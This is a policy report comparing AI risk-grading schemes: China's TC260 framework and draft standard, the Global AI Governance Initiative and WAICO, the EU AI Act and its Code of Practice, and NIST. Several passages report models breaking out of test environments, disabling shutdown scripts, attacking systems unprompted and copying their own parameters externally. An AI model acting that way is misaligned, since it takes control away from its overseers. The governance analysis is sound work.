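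Comments on the draft almost certainly closed on 13 September 2026, although China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give the year as 2027. China Briefing takes the resulting 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. The 2026 date is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, and TC260 also allowed exactly 60 days for a later batch of drafts, which USITO (2026), a trade association for American technology companies in China, lists as open from 26 August to 25 October. The two trackers may have copied the same typing error, so their agreement is weak evidence for 2027. If the year is 2026, the consultation closed the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, and the final standard could arrive much sooner than the trackers suggest.

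The measures for each risk level may come from other documents. China Briefing mentions a January 2026 practice guide on general principles for securing AI applications and a companion guide on ethics from May. In July, TC260 sought participants to draft guidance for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. This fits the Framework's plan for each sector to adapt a common method.

### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

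TC260's framework has covered catastrophic risks since its first version. Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0 mentioned malicious actors gaining knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. Version 2.0 discussed extreme risks in more detail. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert commentary on version 2.0, considered this discussion one of its most important updates.

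Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people, not that an AI system escapes its operators. Anyone counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents could easily confuse the two meanings.

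Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses. One countermeasure in version 2.0 is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. Even perfect filtering would not be enough by itself, because a model that can look up outside documents while answering could still find a dangerous paper and explain it. The drafters warned that extremists could obtain such knowledge through this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation.

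Cyberattack is much more prominent in version 3.0. The preface warns that AI has made attacks more automated and intelligent and allowed attackers to operate at larger scale, and that this is upsetting the balance between attack and defence. TC260 divides the problem into three parts:

- People with little expertise can carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.
- Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may stop working against attacks that adapt.
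- An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system, in severe cases causing a widespread incident without warning.

The last of these combines cyberattack with loss of control. As evidence, TC260 cites tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and broke through the limits of their test environments. It attributes the danger partly to agents that can run programs and use networks without adequate isolation or monitoring. This is more useful to an engineer than a general warning about runaway AI because a company can check permissions and barriers.

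The preface also describes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. This raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what humans can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the five governance principles in version 3.0, with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times.

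The countermeasures are less developed than the warnings. Version 2.0 calls for people to make the final decisions at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. But a shutdown control works only if the system cannot interfere with it, which is harder to ensure for an agent with broad access to the computers it runs on. Version 3.0 reports that some models have disabled shutdown scripts.

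The grading method also suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. For example, a protein-design tool might have only a few hundred users, all in university laboratories. Because its scale is small and its intended scenario is legitimate, only one of the Framework's three factors, the level of intelligence, would indicate a serious danger. Yet a single user might be able to cause a catastrophe. The draft standard could handle this better if assessors include deliberate misuse among the risks, because the severity of that misuse would then raise the grade of the whole application.

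In the introduction to the principles in version 3.0, TC260 calls for active research into consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The clause does not define such risks, propose any norms or name the parties who should agree on them, and it commits nobody to more than research. The same passage calls promoting innovation the "first priority". The clause is still the most important part of version 3.0 for cooperation with other countries, because it officially treats catastrophic risk as a subject for shared rules and foreign officials can quote it to their Chinese counterparts.

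### Standards plan or diplomatic text?

If TC260 writes the Framework mainly for foreign readers, its warnings about catastrophe may be there to make a good impression. If it writes mainly for Chinese companies and ministries, the warnings are better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about and what future rules might cover. Sheehan and Singer give evidence for both readings of version 2.0.

The diplomatic reading is based partly on the Framework's stated purpose of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative and building consensus among governments. TC260 also released official English translations of the first two versions, and the second includes proposals for international cooperation, such as sharing information about emerging AI threats. Chinese state media have promoted this side of the Framework. For example, the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* introduced version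 2.0 under the headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In the official announcement, a CNCERT official hoped it would lead to governance across borders.

As evidence for the domestic reading, Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. They also cite the timing of version 2.0, which TC260 released during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN meetings, China instead launched an initiative on spreading AI through other countries' economies.

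They conclude that the Framework is mainly domestic. They think it lets China lead by example abroad but doesn't lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement. They also expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States will with the NIST framework.

Events since then mostly support them. The call for drafters that followed version 2.0 produced a draft standard within ten months. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, has commissioned 29 mandatory national standards, and the one named in the title of its order covers basic safety requirements for AI agents, the technology that dominates version 3.0. Mandatory standards go well beyond guidance. TC260 again chose Cybersecurity Week for the release of version 3.0.

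Version 3.0 has a stronger international element in places. Besides the clause on catastrophic risk, it calls for making full use of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes as a forum for global AI governance, and it comes with a full English translation. But its section on deepening international consensus takes up about one of the Chinese text's 48 pages, while the safety guidelines for developers, operators and users take up nine.

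The Framework therefore looks like a plan for domestic standards with some diplomatic passages. The material on grading, testing and agents is for people who will have to apply it, and companies can expect much of it to reappear in standards. TC260 cannot turn the call for norms on catastrophic risk or the complaint about export controls into technical requirements for Chinese companies, because both depend on what other governments do.

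## The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) presents it as China's answer to "hard-to-predict risks and challenges that require global response". The United Nations circulated the three-page text, and China submitted it again two years later to a UN panel on science and technology (China, 2025).

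The Initiative makes eleven recommendations. Only the fifth concerns risk levels, in the first of its two sentences.

### The wording on risk levels

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It also recommends "tiered and category-based management for rapid and effective response" and "agile governance", which usually means revising rules quickly as technology changes.

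"Tiered and category-based management" is *fenlei fenji* again. The CAC had used the same Chinese term in the Interim Measures three months earlier, but an English reader might not notice, because the usual translation of the Measures has "graded management by category". The Chinese text of the Initiative also differs from the English in ways that affect the meaning:

| Subject | Official English | Chinese, translated more literally |
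|---|---|---|
| Testing | "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | "risk-level testing and assessment system" (风险等级测试评估体系) |
| Management | "tiered and category-based management" | "management by category and level" (分类分级管理) |
| Selling AI abroad | "strictly abide by their laws" | The same, plus "accept the jurisdiction of their laws" |
| Exclusive groups | "obstruct other countries from developing AI" | "maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development" |
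| Supply chains | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" | "maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain" |

The difference between the English and Chinese versions on testing matters most for grading. In the English version, the risk levels seem to come first and determine the tests, as when a regulator requires tougher tests for high-risk systems. The Chinese phrase can also mean tests that determine a system's risk level, and a country could adopt either idea without the other.

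The translators left out "maliciously" twice. In Framework 3.0, TC260 also alleges malice when it complains about export controls, probably drawing on the Chinese wording.

### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence on risk levels does not specify who assigns them. The next sentence calls on "R&D entities" to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data and keep AI under human control. Developers might therefore grade their own systems, but the text would equally allow a national regulator or an international body to do it.

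The Global AI Governance Initiative also gives no test for assigning a risk level. It does not mention likelihood, severity or capability, set a number of levels, or specify whether the grade applies to a model, an application or an incident. The only consequence it attaches to a high level is a "rapid and effective response", which could mean anything from informal contact to a ban.

Suppose a Chinese company sells a hospital in Zambia an AI tool that decides which patients doctors see first. In China, where nurses check every decision, the company grades the tool as low risk. The Zambian hospital has too few nurses to do this, so the tool is more dangerous there. Under the Initiative's passage on sovereignty, the company must obey Zambian law, and a Zambian grade would presumably take precedence over the company's. But if Zambia has no grading scheme and nobody to run the tests, the company's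 low grade may be the only one available.

Vagueness like this is normal in a statement of principles, and governments with different legal systems would be less likely to endorse a detailed scale. The Initiative also calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which suggests that it was written with national schemes in mind rather than a single global scale. TC260 has since defined five levels for use in China, but the Initiative gives other countries no reason to adopt them.

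### Sovereignty, equal rights and supply chains

The recommendations surrounding the Initiative's sentence on risk limit how a government could use a risk grade. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". It also wants all countries, whatever their size or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI.

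On trade, the Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips the day before Xi's speech.

The Initiative endorses ranking AI by risk. A government that considers the most capable models very dangerous may want to control who can buy the chips to train them, but the Initiative opposes such controls, at least when one country imposes them alone. An American official could argue that a risk level is of little use if it cannot justify withholding anything. A Chinese official could reply that the country with the best chips would then be rating the risk of its competitors' AI.

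Open-source AI raises a similar problem. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", but a serious test might show that a model is too dangerous to release. The Initiative does not explain which principle should take priority.

The text does not mention catastrophic risk by name. The closest passages call for joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, for human control over AI, and for "major countries" in particular to be careful with military AI. The US government could probably accept these more easily than the passages on trade.

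The final recommendation calls for a greater voice for developing countries and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

### The Action Plan of 2025

China followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025), the English text published by China's consulate in Düsseldorf, describes AI as an "international public good" and refers to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024.

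The Plan's passage on safety repeats the Initiative's risk language a little more cautiously. It calls on countries to explore managing AI risk by category and level, while the Initiative calls on them to do it. The Plan still does not define the levels or name who would assess the risks. It also calls on countries to build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Sharing threat information is the most practical of these for catastrophic risk, since two governments can warn each other about an attack without agreeing on how to grade risk.

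China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference. The 2026 conference produced two further plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). It also set up the organisation Li had proposed.

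### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine governments signed the founding treaty of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhuanet and other media.

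SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names 37 of them:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

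The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU member state. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and people. The estimate for people looks high, since recent population figures add up to about 40% of the world total. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

The organisation may not legally exist yet. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026). China ratified it first, by a decision of its national legislature's Standing Committee on 6 November, so two more were then needed.

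A Council of all the members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything, and it must try to reach consensus before voting by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. Magliveras is more worried about the early days, and warns that if only three countries have ratified, a meeting of two could take a decision with one vote in favour. That could happen only if the other country abstained, since one vote is not two-thirds of two, but an organisation of three countries could still hardly claim to represent the world.

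The organisation can receive money from members, other governments, companies, individuals and paid projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore donate if the Council agreed.

WAICO has no grading work among the functions that Magliveras lists. They are:

- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it
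- training people and building up countries' capacity to use AI
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation and open-source development
- promoting global governance in line with the UN process
- working with other international organisations.

One of the treaty's general purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of these functions involves testing a model, inspecting a company or punishing anyone. The treaty also limits the organisation to civilian AI, so it cannot act on the Initiative's request for restraint in military AI. However, Magliveras raises the possibility of the organisation one day issuing legally binding principles.

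Grading is most likely to enter WAICO's work through standards. The RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Once TC260 finishes its five-level standard for AI applications, China could offer it to the other members as a model. The Council can also set up working groups, one of which could compare national grading schemes. There is no sign yet that either has happened.

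### The case for an offer of shared rules

China addressed the Initiative to all countries and asked for rules "based on broad consensus". WAICO is open to every state and sets no political or technical conditions for membership, although its Council must approve each application. WAICO can also admit non-members as observers, so the United States could in principle attend without joining.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative and arguing that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Xinhua is a state news agency and had an incentive to quote his most favourable remarks. Still, his presence makes it harder to dismiss the organisation as directed against the UN.

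The Initiative also has a gap to fill because, as Magliveras points out, the UN's AI bodies cannot make binding rules and nobody there is negotiating a treaty. China has also applied the risk language at home, in a draft standard that tells companies how to grade their products. This suggests that the language is more than a diplomatic slogan.

This evidence is stronger for the Initiative's sentence on risk than for WAICO. Chinese regulators have worked on grading for years, but SESEC describes WAICO's published priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN.

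### The case for a bid for influence

Xi launched the Initiative at a forum for China's development partners, and Xinhua reports that he described WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries). According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The magazine, summarising the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. This is in tension with the Initiative, in which China supported talks about such an institution within the UN framework.

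Some Chinese media openly celebrate this influence. The state-run site China.org.cn published a commentary titled *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026) within a week of the signing.

CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked several experts which interests the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) serves. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building parallel institutions to make its state-centred approach seem normal. He says WAICO does not have to replace any existing body, because it can train officials and coordinate standards, and its members can then promote Chinese positions in more influential bodies.

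Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and doubts that it is mainly about writing rules. Norms may spread through cheap Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through documents, while the members become a dependable group of supporters for China at the UN. The Zambian hospital shows how this could work. A country that buys Chinese tools and sends its officials to Chinese courses might well adopt Chinese risk levels too, because they come with the product.

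Blablová's account fits the evidence best so far. The training places and the matching of buyers with suppliers are concrete, while the work on common rules so far exists only in the text of a treaty. But China can gain influence while giving useful help, and a country without AI engineers may gain a good deal from the training and matching. Thirty-eight governments signed the treaty, but their signatures are weak evidence that they support China's ideas on risk.

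Washington seems to see two competing camps. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If countries have to choose, American allies will find it harder to accept a risk scale that WAICO endorses, even a sensible one.

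For catastrophic risk, the more serious limit is that WAICO does not include the United States, where companies build many of the most capable models. Its members could agree on a common scale without affecting any of those companies, which is one reason the bilateral talks between Washington and Beijing matter. WAICO could still make Chinese models safer. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or prompt into bypassing their safeguards, than Western ones. Stricter testing of those models would protect people in every country that uses them, even if China's main motive were influence.

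## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties and fines to its risk tiers, unlike the Global AI Governance Initiative and TC260's framework. It binds any company that offers AI systems or models in the EU, including Chinese and American ones. Article 3 defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but companies do not score their systems on a matrix. The EU's legislators did most of the grading when they wrote the law, by listing practices to ban and uses to treat as high-risk. A company mostly finds its system's tier by checking those lists.

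### The tiers and their names

People usually draw the Act as a pyramid with four tiers, but only "high-risk" is the Act's own name for one of them.

| Usual label | What the Act has instead | Source in the Act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibited AI practices | Article 5 | Social scoring |
| High risk | High-risk AI systems | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Software that ranks job applicants |
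| Limited risk | Transparency obligations | Article 50 | Chatbot |
| Minimal or no risk | No category | None | Spam filter |

CMS, like many law firms, describes chatbots as "limited risk" and spam filters as "minimal or no risk", but no article of the Act creates a category with either name. In the 2024 text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, "unacceptable risk" appears in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) but not in Article 5. The recitals also use "limited risks" to describe narrow office tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, that can take a system out of the high-risk tier. They do not apply the phrase to chatbots.

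The pyramid also doesn't show that a system can belong to more than one tier. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls systems with transparency duties a third category, but these duties can apply in addition to those of another tier. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that they are talking to a machine.

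### Bans and transparency duties

Article 5 now contains ten bans, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Eight of them date from the original text:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
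- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- identifying people live in public places for the police, with some exceptions.

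The other two bans come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment to the Act. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks these bans by selling a system for that purpose. Even without that intent, it breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

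A company that breaks any of the ten bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

Article 50 requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people if a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.

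The Act imposes hardly any duties on the provider of a spam filter or the organisations that use it. They must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but the July law clarifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. *Article 6* sets two conditions for the first case. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an independent assessment of the product. The list includes laws on lifts, toys and medical devices.

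The July law narrowed this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lift software that predicts which floors will be busy would normally stay out of the high-risk tier, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not. The law also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

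The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III* gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that monitors pressure in a city's water mains could therefore be high-risk, but one that answers questions about water bills would not be.

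### How a provider can argue its way out

A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To use this exemption, its provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
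- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The European Commission has published examples from recruitment:

| Tool | Result | Reason |
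|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and gives them risk scores | High-risk | It profiles people |
| Confirms a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Audits past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | Exempt | It detects patterns in finished decisions |
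| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a job | Not on the list | The candidate controls it, outside the employer's selection process |

The main question is how much the system influences the decision. Letting a human override the system is not enough, because recruiters may rely on its ranking anyway. A tool that summarises each CV in three sentences is a harder case. It does preparatory work, but a recruiter with 800 applications may read only the summaries.

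The Commission's examples are not entirely clear on the conditions for exemption. For instance, the Commission exempts a tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database and calls this a narrow procedural task, but cites the provision on preparatory work.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give that reasoning to the authorities if asked. Regulators can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) did not appear until May.

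### Duties for high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- check the quality of the training data, including for bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

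Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. Under the European Union's July law, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list that can require an outside assessor.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. Smuha explains that public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

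The Act does not divide its high-risk tier into levels. The provider of a tool that ranks CVs has the same list of duties as the provider of a system that monitors a city's water pressure, although the latter should have to do much more to manage its system's risks.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate tier, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, that deals with large-scale dangers from a model itself, whatever its use. The European Commission says the tier covers the most advanced models and others with an equivalent impact.

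*Article 51* places a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* explains are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The test is therefore relative, so an ability that puts a model in the tier one year may be ordinary two years later.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common estimate of training compute is:

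C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same data, C is about 6.3 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The developer must also count the compute it used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

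A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it a practical trigger. Compute is a much weaker guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect this, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, compute, autonomy, reach and the tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model could therefore enter the tier without being the most capable. TC260 also treats scale of use as a factor in its five levels.

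A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. This is stricter than the rule for Annex III systems, whose providers can exempt themselves.

*Article 55* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must test the model, including by simulating attacks and misuse, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

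Systemic risk in the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons, and models that copy themselves, but also effects on democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a model's systemic risks or when they are low enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives much more detail. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. CSET considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

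Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the binding duties in Article 55. According to the July law, codes of practice do not create a legal presumption that a company has met its obligations, so signing does not by itself establish compliance.

Signatories must assess every model in this tier for four named risks:

| Risk | What it covers |
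|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials much easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

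They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

For each of the four named risks, the developer must define its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, depend at least partly on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a developer might choose these:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps a beginner exploit known software flaws.
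- **Tier 2:** it breaks into a small company's test network without human help.
- **Tier 3:** it finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended infrastructure.

If tests put a new model in tier 2, the developer must explain which safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It must also estimate when it will have a model in tier 3. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead as planned, and may have to restrict the model, delay its release or withdraw it.

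Because each company defines its own tiers, the same model may be in tier 2 at one company and tier 1 at another. Each company also decides what level of risk is acceptable, although it must justify this to the Commission's AI Office. METR based its sample framework mainly on the Code but does not believe that the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company could probably include all the right sections in its own framework and still have a dangerous model.

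The Code sets common deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer, and ten days for a death (Samwald et al.). These deadlines are the closest the Code comes to a common ranking of harms, but they probably reflect how fast each kind of damage can spread more than how bad it is.

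### What applies in December 2026

The July law delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in products. The current dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

| Rules | Apply from | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
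| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Two new bans | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The legislators delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The delay may have effects beyond the new deadlines, because a company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. The requirements apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

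For now, a company that sells hiring software in the EU does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, while the developer of a frontier model must already assess and reduce its systemic risks. The AI Office has enforced the model rules since August. The July law also put it in charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its language model.

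### Where catastrophic risk fits

The pyramid grades uses by their effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. A general-purpose chatbot that could help someone make a nerve agent may have only transparency duties under the pyramid, because nobody sells the chatbot for that purpose. The Act therefore addresses catastrophic risk almost entirely in the model tier. The main exception is critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill many people. Providers of high-risk systems for infrastructure must protect them from attackers, but this duty doesn't cover other AI systems that attackers might use.

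The Code of Practice is therefore the right EU document to compare with TC260's warnings about weapons and loss of control. Using the pyramid instead would wrongly suggest that the EU does little to address catastrophic risk. The structures still differ, because TC260 grades everyday and extreme risks on one five-level scale, while the EU grades uses and models separately.

Some dangerous systems could fall outside both European schemes. A specialised model that designs viruses might be unable to do unrelated tasks, so it would probably not count as general-purpose, however dangerous it was. It would also not fit any of the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission can add new uses to the Annex only within those areas, so the EU would probably need new legislation to cover such a model. The Act also excludes AI that is solely for military, defence or national security purposes, including some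 of the systems most likely to be involved in a catastrophe.

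## The NIST framework and other American risk categories

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Each organisation decides for itself which risks are high and how much risk to accept. Unlike the EU AI Act, the framework has no tiers, though some summaries of AI regulation say it does. The American thresholds are in White House instructions to federal agencies and in state laws on frontier models.

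### Four functions and no tiers

NIST defines risk much as the EU does, and divides the work of managing it into four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, including how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible |
| Map | Describes the system, its purpose and the people it could affect |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each one |

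The framework breaks these functions into 72 more specific outcomes, one of which is a decision on whether the system should go ahead.

NIST says its framework can help an organisation prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Tolerance can depend on the law, the industry and the particular use, and it can change over time. NIST also leaves each organisation to judge which risks are highest and therefore deserve the most urgent and thorough treatment, and it notes that trying to eliminate every risk can waste effort.

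One passage in the NIST framework comes close to setting a top tier. NIST advises developers and users to safely stop work on a system that presents unacceptable risk until they can manage that risk. Its three examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and cases where "catastrophic risks are present". However, NIST doesn't define a catastrophic risk, and nobody enforces the advice.

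Suppose two travel insurers buy the same AI tool to decide claims, and each receives 50,000 valid claims a year. Both find in tests that the tool rejects 2% of valid claims, so each can expect to wrongly refuse 1,000 claims a year. The first insurer's staff used to reject 3% of valid claims, and its policy is to accept any tool with a lower error rate than theirs. It ranks the risk as low and launches the tool. The second insurer allows an error rate of at most 1%, so it puts the same risk at the top of its list and has a person review every rejection.

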